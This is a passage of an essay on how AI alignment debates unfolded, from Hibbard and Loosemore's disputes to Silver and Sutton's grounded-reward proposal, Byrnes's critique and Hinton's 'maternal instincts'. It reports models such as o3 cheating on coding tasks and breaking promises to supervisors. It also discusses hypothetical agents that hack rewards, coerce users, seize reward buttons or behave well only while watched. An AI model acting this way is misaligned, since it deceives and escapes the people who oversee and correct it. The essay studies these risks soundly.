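Hibbard was more worried about what he called the political risk, that a machine would understand its owners perfectly and help them dominate everyone else. He thought experts who dismissed the dangers of AI had considered only whether it might escape human control, not what a small group might do with a machine that stayed under control. He wanted a public movement like those for civil rights and arms control, and thought it might grow out of existing worries about privacy and lost jobs.

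Muehlhauser shared the worry but doubted that the public, or even experts, would make wise decisions about something so complicated. He was just as worried about well-meaning designers who didn't take unintended consequences seriously. He also thought that persuading a few leading scientists might slow AI research, and mentioned Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. Hibbard thought slowing it was impossible because businesses, armies and medical researchers all had strong reasons to go faster.

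One reader of the dialogue was less worried about machines that serve only a few people. The reader argued that if such a machine used 0.001% of its resources for things everyone else cared about, the outcome would be only 100,000 times worse than with a machine that served everybody. That difference, on the reader's account, is negligible compared with the difference between either outcome and extinction. The argument assumes that the machine's owners would care a little about other people and that doubling the resources doubles the good they do. It also leaves out anything the owners might do to the people they ruled.

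### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

Richard Loosemore took Hibbard's side in the smiley-face dispute at an AAAI symposium in 2014. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) attacked three scenarios: Omohundro's machine that grabs resources, Yudkowsky's machine that makes smiley faces, and one that tries to make people happy by forcing them onto dopamine drips. Loosemore thought Hibbard had reasonably asked how a machine could be both unstoppable and so foolish, and he tried to show that such a machine would contradict itself.

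His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be mistaken, and it has to cut its searches short.
2. Its designers tell it that the dopamine plan results from a mistake in its design.
3. If it carries on regardless, it is treating its own conclusion as beyond correction. Loosemore called this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
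4. A machine can't coherently know that it makes mistakes and also act as though it never does.

Loosemore concluded that a machine built this way would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. In a longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2015), he added that a machine that ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip has probably ignored inconvenient evidence throughout its development, and so could hardly have become superintelligent.

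This would be a good argument if the machine were wrong about a fact. If it believed that people enjoy being on the drip, and ignored its designers when they showed it that people don't, it would be a poor reasoner. But the machine in the scenario may be right about every fact, including what its designers intended. The following scores are invented.

| Plan | Pleasure produced | Score by what the designers meant |
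|---|---|---|
| Put everyone on a drip | 10 | 0 |
| Help people live well | 6 | 9 |

A machine that maximises pleasure chooses the drip, because it scores 10 for pleasure and the other plan scores 6. The machine can be certain that its designers would prefer the other plan, and even that they made a programming error, but neither belief changes the scores it uses to choose. Similarly, people who use contraception may know that sex evolved because it leads to children, yet they see no contradiction in having sex without wanting children.

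The case is different for a machine that treats its goal as an estimate of what its designers meant. Suppose that after hearing their objection, it assigns a 95% probability to the right-hand column being its true goal and 5% to the pleasure column. The drip is then worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and helping people live well is worth 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 9 = 8.85. Loosemore is right that this machine should listen to its designers, but they have to build it to treat its goal this way. Yudkowsky had proposed a similar design in 2001 and later gave it up, partly because he no longer expected a machine to adopt its programmers' intentions just by recognising them.

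### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger, a contributor to LessWrong, wrote the main reply in 2013, before Loosemore's symposium paper. He was answering an earlier article in which Loosemore had argued that a machine unable to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would be too confused to be dangerous. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand the difference, but thought it might not care, because its designers had written its goal before it understood such distinctions.

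Bensinger distinguished the first program, which people write, from the superintelligence it might turn into. The superintelligence could explain exactly what its designers should have written, but they can't ask it before it exists. The designers might tell the first program to adopt human values once it is clever enough to understand them. But they would have to write that instruction in code, and if they made a slight mistake, the finished machine would have no reason to correct it. Bensinger argued that designers who could write the instruction correctly would already have solved the problem.

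Another participant objected that each generation of software had been better than the last at doing what people mean, and asked why this trend would reverse in a machine good enough at everything else to overpower humanity. Bensinger replied that an error in grammar is an error only by a standard people happen to value. He argued that a machine improving itself has a reason to correct its false beliefs, because they hinder almost any goal, but has no such reason to correct a goal that people dislike.

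Bensinger's argument answers the claim of incoherence, but only part of the argument from past software. Developers test their programs and would normally notice a machine that kept misinterpreting their requests. The trend would then continue unless the machine behaved well only while people could correct it, a possibility Yudkowsky had warned of in 2003. Bensinger's argument shows that such a machine is possible, but not that developers are likely to build one.

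Loosemore made a better point about consent. Yudkowsky had written in 2011 that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore suggested separate "checking code" that would compare each plan with what the programmers said they wanted, and he asked why the machine would rewire them before checking whether they wanted that. It wouldn't, if the check really came first. But Yudkowsky's example was about a machine that maximises satisfaction, which is different from one forbidden to act without permission.

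But such a rule is easy to get wrong. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device that makes chosen outcomes happen. It has a button that users can press if they regret a wish, and its designers have made a pressed button count as a terrible outcome. A user wishes for something foolish and reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls and kills them first. Because the button was never pressed, the device has done well by its own standard. A rule that requires an explicit "yes" would prevent this failure, but a machine could still get permission by describing its plan misleadingly.

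Loosemore's second defence was to propose a different kind of machine. He thought the frightening scenarios assumed a program that reasons in explicit statements and maximises an explicit utility. He preferred "swarm relaxation", in which a very large number of simple units settle on an answer that satisfies as many weak constraints as possible. No single constraint would be decisive, so one badly written goal couldn't ruin the result. He counted the roughly seven billion living humans as working examples of this design, and said there was no working example of the logical kind at a human level.

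In the discussion of his essay, Loosemore argued that such a machine would go badly wrong only if thousands of constraints failed independently at the same time. If ten constraints each fail independently one time in ten, all ten will fail together one time in ten billion. But if a single fault also has a 1% chance of disabling all of them, the risk is at least 1%. A training process that rewards the wrong behaviour could be such a fault, because it adjusts the whole network at once. The human examples aren't very reassuring either, since people with ordinary brains have organised massacres.

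### Did anyone change their position?

Loosemore replied in 2013 that Bensinger had answered something he hadn't said, and offered a shorter statement of his argument that he thought nobody could misread. He was partly clarifying his argument, but he also changed its emphasis. His earlier article had stressed that a machine so confused would never become powerful, while the 2014 paper stressed a contradiction between what the machine knows and what it does. Bensinger's reply may have prompted the change, since it had made the question of understanding much less important.

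The 2015 version was also a little more cautious. In the 2014 abstract, the machine modifies itself "to make itself safe", but a year later it becomes "less unstable, and (probably) safer". Loosemore now acknowledged that nobody had built a complete swarm-relaxation intelligence. He didn't say why he had softened the claim, and he still concluded that even the worst design of the logical kind would never behave as the scenarios predicted. He said the essay had provoked some very thoughtful discussion, which gave him at least two more papers to write, but he didn't say that anyone had persuaded him.

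Loosemore's critics also kept their main argument, but one of them, a commenter, conceded a point about wording. Muehlhauser's list of frequently asked questions had said that a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence" might rewire people to be happy in jars. The commenter agreed that this was a misleading description of a machine that only maximises happiness. Loosemore's complaint was justified, because a machine that designers had succeeded in making benevolent wouldn't put anyone in a jar.

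### What language models changed

From 2023, some critics of the early warnings pointed to language models, which give sensible answers to moral questions and usually do what their users mean. They thought this should count against the claim, made around 2015, that it would be hard to build a general AI that followed human values. The usual reply was that the warnings had been about getting a machine to care about human values, not about getting it to understand them. The critics answered that the models carry out instructions as well as understand them.

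Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, complaining that people were misrepresenting it as predicting that superintelligent machines would fail to understand human values. He said it was about how complicated those values are, and therefore how much a designer has to get into a machine's goals.

The earlier record mostly supports him. In 2008 he wrote on his blog that an intelligent machine would certainly learn what people approve of, and in 2012 Muehlhauser agreed with Hibbard that a superintelligence could learn human values. Neither had predicted that understanding would be the obstacle for such a machine.

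But language models count against part of what the institute's side had expected. Muehlhauser thought people might have to solve much of philosophy before they could tell a machine what they valued. Bensinger's first objection to instructing the machine in plain language was that the initial program might be too simple to understand. The language models of 2023 could explain why nobody would want to live on a dopamine drip, but couldn't reliably finish a day's programming work. Machines therefore came to understand ordinary human wishes well before superintelligence, and developers can use that understanding in training. Hibbard expected machines to learn values from examples better than people could write them down, and his expectation looks more accurate by comparison.

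Loosemore also deserves some credit, because language models are large networks without an explicit list of goals, closer to his swarm than to the logical machine he criticised. Bensinger's argument is weaker for language models because he was describing a machine that follows a utility function exactly as somebody wrote it. Nobody has written one for a language model, so it has no exact formula to follow against its designers' wishes.

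The evidence is much less favourable to Loosemore's expectation that his kind of machine would be inherently stable. METR, which tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and other recent models had cheated on programming tasks by exploiting faults in the scoring. When researchers asked, the models could say that users did not want this. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested also usually broke its promise to a supervisor if it believed its grader rewarded finishing the task.

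These models could state the rule and still break it, so Muehlhauser's distinction between capability and motivation applies to real systems. Hibbard's 2012 claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine will be able to learn what people value is no longer enough. But in neither result did a machine pursue a fixed goal of its own against humanity. When the same version of o3 believed that its grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise. Its behavior depended heavily on what it had learned to expect from training, so better training might improve that behavior. The tests also do not show how a much more capable model would behave if people could no longer correct it.

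It also remains unclear how closely a machine's motives have to match human values. In 2012, Hibbard told Muehlhauser that there was no perfect way to combine people's values but a range of adequate ones, and asked how narrow the target was. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argued more recently that the target may be fairly wide. The essay accepts that alien motives, or even human ones with small flaws, would be a problem in some kinds of system, but argues that developers should aim for AI that follows instructions safely, which allows for much more error. On this view, the most important requirement is that the machine reliably refuses to go rogue, even if its other values are a little strange.

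This aim is more modest than getting a machine to pursue everything people care about, and today's models are closer to it. The machine must still refuse when training has rewarded the opposite, and o3 did not keep its promise in that situation. Even if this aim were met, the political risk Hibbard raised would remain, because an AI that follows instructions does what its owners tell it. His redesign collected ratings from everyone on its list, but a machine that safely obeys a small group could do what he feared.

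## How published criticism fares in other sciences and in alignment since 2015

Hibbard took eleven years to admit the error in his 2001 column, and few of the other designers conceded much to a named critic. Criticism often has little visible effect in established sciences too.

### What happens after a rebuttal

In *Do Rebuttals Affect Future Science?* (2011), Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn studied whether rebuttals affect later research, using seven prominent fisheries papers and the 24 rebuttals published against them. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011), later papers cited the originals 2,982 times and the rebuttals 323 times, or about 426 citations per original and 13 per rebuttal. On average, the originals received 17 times as many citations per year as the rebuttals.

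Banobi and her colleagues also scored how far citing authors accepted the original claims, with 5 meaning wholehearted support and 3 meaning neutrality. Even authors who had found a rebuttal moved only from 5 to 3, although every rebuttal argued that the original interpretation was wrong. The blog botgadget (2016) quotes the researchers as adding that 8% of the papers citing a rebuttal treated it as support for the original.

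The study covers only seven papers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is something fishy going on* (2011) points out that all seven came from one field and appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, where papers tend to attract citations whatever their critics write. Hilborn also had a personal interest in the subject, because he had written three of the ten rebuttals to a 2006 paper by Boris Worm and colleagues, who projected that every species then being fished would collapse by mid-century.

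That paper also shows why citation counts can mislead. Branch (2013), in *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper*, examined 664 papers that cited the original and found that only 11% mentioned its projection for 2048. Most cited it for something else, so their authors could ignore the rebuttals without accepting the disputed claim.

Paul von Hippel's *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022) tracked citations to 98 psychology articles from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate in a project published in 2015. Compared with a successful replication, a failed one reduced later citations by only 5% to 9%, a drop he could not distinguish from no effect. Fewer than 3% of the papers citing the original articles also cited the replication.

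Authors often don't reply to published criticism of their work. *Adequacy of authors' replies to criticism raised in electronic letters to the editor* (Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues, 2010) examined 350 research papers in the medical journal *BMJ*, which lets readers post responses online. For 105 of the papers, readers had raised a problem serious enough to undermine the results or make them less reliable. The authors replied in 47 of these cases (45%), and were no more likely to reply when the criticism was more severe. Critics rated the adequacy of the replies much lower than the journal's editors did.

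Critics may gain little from publishing their criticism. The economist Arthur Diamond studied the careers of chemists who wrote about polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, these chemists received fewer citations afterwards, whether they had supported or disputed the claim, and Diamond valued the loss at $13,000 to $19,000 over a lifetime. The blogger doubted that writing against polywater had caused the loss.

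### When opponents work together

After an exchange of papers, Worm and Hilborn eventually met for a radio programme, found that they agreed more than they had expected, and assembled a joint team to analyse the data. *Rebuilding Global Fisheries* (2009) partly supported each man's original position. It reported that fishing pressure had fallen in five of ten well-studied ecosystems, but that 63% of assessed fish stocks still needed to recover.

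In what psychologists call an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree in advance on a test, often with a neutral referee, and publish the result together. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that people's day-to-day happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth later found that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth, with Barbara Mellers as referee, suspected that the 2010 questions had measured misery better than happiness. When they reanalysed Killingsworth's data in 2023, they found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth of people, at about $100,000, and kept rising with income for everyone else.

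In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about an AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics, and had them read about, debate and forecast AI risk for eight weeks. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

The institute also looked for questions about the near future whose answers would bring the groups together, but the best one it found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Kahneman and Killingsworth could settle their dispute because they had thousands of people's answers to reanalyse. The two AI groups mostly agreed about the next few years and disagreed about what would come later, so they had nothing comparable to test. An AI researcher who doesn't change position after an argument may therefore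 be stubborn, or may not have seen any evidence that should change it.

### Lakatos and the hollow cube

Counting replies doesn't show whether they are any good. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, proposed a way to judge them in *Proofs and Refutations*, which first appeared as articles in 1963 and 1964. He wrote it as a classroom discussion of a formula about polyhedra, solids with flat faces. If $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then

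$$V - E + F = 2.$$

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

The teacher gives a proof by the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy. The first step is to remove one face, so that the total should now be 1, and stretch the remaining surface flat. The next is to draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total unchanged. The final step is to remove triangles from the outside, one by one, in an order that also leaves the total unchanged, until one is left. That triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as required.

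A pupil objects with a cube that has a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Lakatos's pupils answer the counterexample in several ways, including these:

| Answer | What the defender says | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the example | "That isn't a real polyhedron." | The formula survives because the definition has changed |
| Restrict the claim | "The formula holds for solids with no dents or holes." | The formula is safe, but covers fewer solids than it could |
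| Change the assumption at fault | "The proof assumed that we can stretch the surface flat, so the theorem must require this." | The formula covers every solid for which that step works, provided the other steps do too |

Lakatos preferred the third answer because it explains the failure. The hollow cube's surface is in two separate pieces, so nobody can stretch it flat after removing one face. The third answer also keeps shapes that satisfy the formula but that the second would exclude, such as a cube with a pyramid-shaped dent in one face, which has 9 corners, 16 edges and 9 faces.

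The third answer can lead to another counterexample. When a small cube sits in the middle of the top of a large one, vertices minus edges plus faces is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. This surface stretches flat, but one of its faces is a ring, and a line from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge doesn't cut the ring in two. The proof therefore needs a second condition, about faces.

Hibbard gave the first kind of answer when he said that a machine fooled by smiley faces wouldn't be intelligent. He came closer to the third in 2012, when he recognized that his design assumed the people being satisfied would stay the same. The comparison with Lakatos's pupils is limited because Hibbard's early critics had no written proof to search for the bad step.

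### How AI safety researchers publish and argue

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton University studied the AI safety community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They traced many of its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and to longtermism, which stresses the interests of future generations. They found four activities that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. In their account, these activities both produce claims about AI and recruit people who take those claims seriously.

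A forum critic can publish within days and anyone can reply underneath, which is an advantage over the journals that Gøtzsche studied. But a community that selects its members partly for their concern about AI may be slow to notice objections to that concern, and people outside it have no obligation to read its posts.

In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller analyzed 6,442 papers from machine-learning and language-processing conferences. They found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, and that about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two. This division resembles the earlier one between academic machine ethicists and the Singularity Institute's circle, though the groups and their subjects have changed.

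### Rewards grounded in the world

In April 2025 two leading reinforcement-learning researchers, David Silver and Richard Sutton, made a proposal that resembles Hibbard's. Silver had led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and Sutton had helped found the modern field. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argued that AI trained on human writing and human ratings can't go far beyond what people already know. For example, an expert who judges a cake recipe before anyone bakes it will reject good recipes that look strange. Silver and Sutton wanted agents to learn from "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happened, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels, a user's heart rate, or whether the person who ate the cake enjoyed it.

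A single measurement wouldn't let users direct the agent towards whatever they wanted. Silver and Sutton therefore suggested that a neural network could compute the reward, combining measurements according to the user's goal. The user would report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network. In a simple version, the reward is

$$r = \sum_i w_i s_i,$$

where each $s_i$ is a measurement and the network adjusts the weights $w_i$ to increase the user's satisfaction. As in Hibbard's 2004 design, people keep correcting the part that supplies the reward.

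Silver and Sutton also answered the old objection that a machine told to make paperclips might turn the whole planet into them. They argued that people would show concern and the reward would change before that happened, but added that there was "no guarantee of perfect alignment". In Lakatos's terms this is a good kind of answer, because it gives up the assumption that the machine's goal stays fixed. But it also assumes that people can still correct the machine when they need to, and Silver and Sutton had just warned that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

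"The Era of Experience" cited a 2003 paper by Bostrom for its paperclip example, but not Hibbard, Dewey, or Ring and Orseau. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of this kind of agent, noticed the omission. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he wrote that the plan's flaws were already well known in 2011, and gave Dewey's paper as his example.

Byrnes first criticized the measurements. An agent rewarded for steps recorded by a wearable tracker can attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for reported satisfaction can force the user to report being satisfied. The table below uses invented numbers to show how the two objections are related. At first the reward is the number of steps, in thousands, plus twice the user's satisfaction out of 10. After the user complains about the paint shaker, the network stops counting steps.

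| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Reported satisfaction | Reward at first | Reward after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach the user | 9 | 8 | 25 | 16 |
| Attach the tracker to a paint shaker | 40 | 2 | 44 | 4 |
| Threaten the user into walking and reporting satisfaction | 20 | 10 | 40 | 20 |

The correction works against the paint shaker, but threats now earn more reward than coaching. Byrnes compared the possible settings of such a reward function to a "100-dimensional snake pit", where choosing cleverly doesn't help because every choice is bad, though he hadn't shown that every setting was bad. He invited Silver to write the reward function out for others to examine, which is a reasonable request of people who say they have a sketch of a solution.

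Developers normally switch off an agent that misbehaves, change its reward and train it again. Byrnes next objected that he expected this to keep working, and to make money, only until agents could plan well enough to treat their developers' intervention as an obstacle. Yudkowsky had given Hibbard much the same warning in 2003.

Even a perfect reward function might not be enough, because an agent of this kind chooses plans by a learned estimate of future reward, and the estimate can be wrong in situations the agent hasn't met. Byrnes compared this with people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, although their brains would reward them for taking it. Those people are acting sensibly, but a programmer whose agent did the same would find it pursuing something other than what the reward function specified.

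Byrnes also expected agents that learn from rewards to be callous by default. Language models often seem kind because they learn by imitating human text. An agent that learns from rewards and sees someone queuing for ice cream learns only that queuing leads to ice cream. It doesn't develop a wish to queue politely unless politeness is rewarded. Most people have such wishes because of something in the brain's reward system, and Byrnes had been trying to identify what it was. He admitted that he had no solution either.

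I think Byrnes is right that the proposal doesn't meet its own aim of producing agents that users can reliably steer. He is less convincing when he says we can be "all-but-certain" that a kind-looking agent of this type is pretending, because the algorithms he has in mind don't exist yet. One commenter suggested that rewards might instead build up a loose collection of habits and aversions, as they seem to in people.

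Another commenter thought that companies would have to solve the problem, since an agent that fakes its results is useless to them. Byrnes replied that an owner could hold a reward button and press it only after, say, a billion dollars had safely reached the bank. The agent would then do real work until it could seize the button. This is a good answer for tasks whose results people can check. Byrnes conceded that this method wouldn't produce reliable alignment research, because people can be persuaded by bad arguments about alignment.

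### Did Silver and Sutton answer?

By 25 April Sutton had replied on the social network X, and Byrnes had responded with a thread of his own. In a speech that September, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Sutton called fear of AI exaggerated and "stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it". This rejects the worry in general by questioning the motives of those who spread it. Even if he is right about their motives, that does not answer the objection that the paint shaker still earns the reward.

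Some of the disagreement is about aims. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat describes a 2023 discussion in which Sutton argued that it might be desirable, even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day. Someone who believes this has less reason to see a loss of control as a failure. But the 2025 chapter offered a way to steer agents towards what their users want, so it is fair to judge the proposal by whether it would do that.

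Silver is not known to have published a reply to Byrnes. He had already said, on a podcast Byrnes quoted, that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research. He continued to argue for learning from experience, including at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, as Physics World reported. He then left Google DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026.

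That month Silver offered another safeguard. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, a *WIRED* profile, he said that developing agents inside simulations would let researchers see how they behave towards others, including less intelligent ones. This counts as a repair because it adds a test but keeps reward as the source of the goal. There is no sign that Byrnes prompted it. Ravi Mhatre, one of the company's investors, says he pressed Silver about safety, so he is at least as likely to have prompted it.

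Testing in simulation is sensible and should catch a careless agent, but it is much less useful against the agent Byrnes described, which behaves well while it is weak and people are watching. Sutton has since cofounded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their view that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. If they are right, good behaviour in a simulator is also limited evidence about behaviour outside it.

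Byrnes has also kept his position. In *Foom & Doom 2*, published in June 2025, he again argued that programmers must write reward functions in code, where it is harder to express what they want than in ordinary language.

### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on neural networks, made a simpler proposal in August 2025. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he wanted to give AI "maternal instincts" to counter its tendency to seek more control. He told a conference in Las Vegas that a mother controlled by her baby is the only good example of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’* (Shibu, 2025) describes the aim as systems that "care deeply about people".

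Hibbard also used a mother as his model in 2001, but he said how to produce the love, by rewarding the machine for human happiness. Hinton acknowledged that he didn't know how to do it technically. His proposal is therefore hard to refute or use. If engineers tried to create the instinct by rewarding a machine for contented people, they would repeat the fault Hibbard admitted in 2012. Byrnes is trying to supply the missing method by searching for the source of kindness in the brain.

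The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, thought Hinton's aim was the wrong way to frame the problem. She wanted AI that preserves people's dignity and their ability to make their own decisions. Hinton's own explanation gives her objection some force. TechCentral.ie (2026), in a critical column, quotes him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". That is reassuring if the machine has the right instincts, but if its makers have got them slightly wrong, they can't dismiss it or use Silver and Sutton's remedy of correcting the goal later.

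Hinton has repeated the idea since then without supplying a method. Zhao (2025) interviewed him about it in December for *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, and he returned to it on Canadian radio in February 2026. According to the TechCentral.ie column, he has also expanded the idea, but no reply to Li or any other named critic is known.
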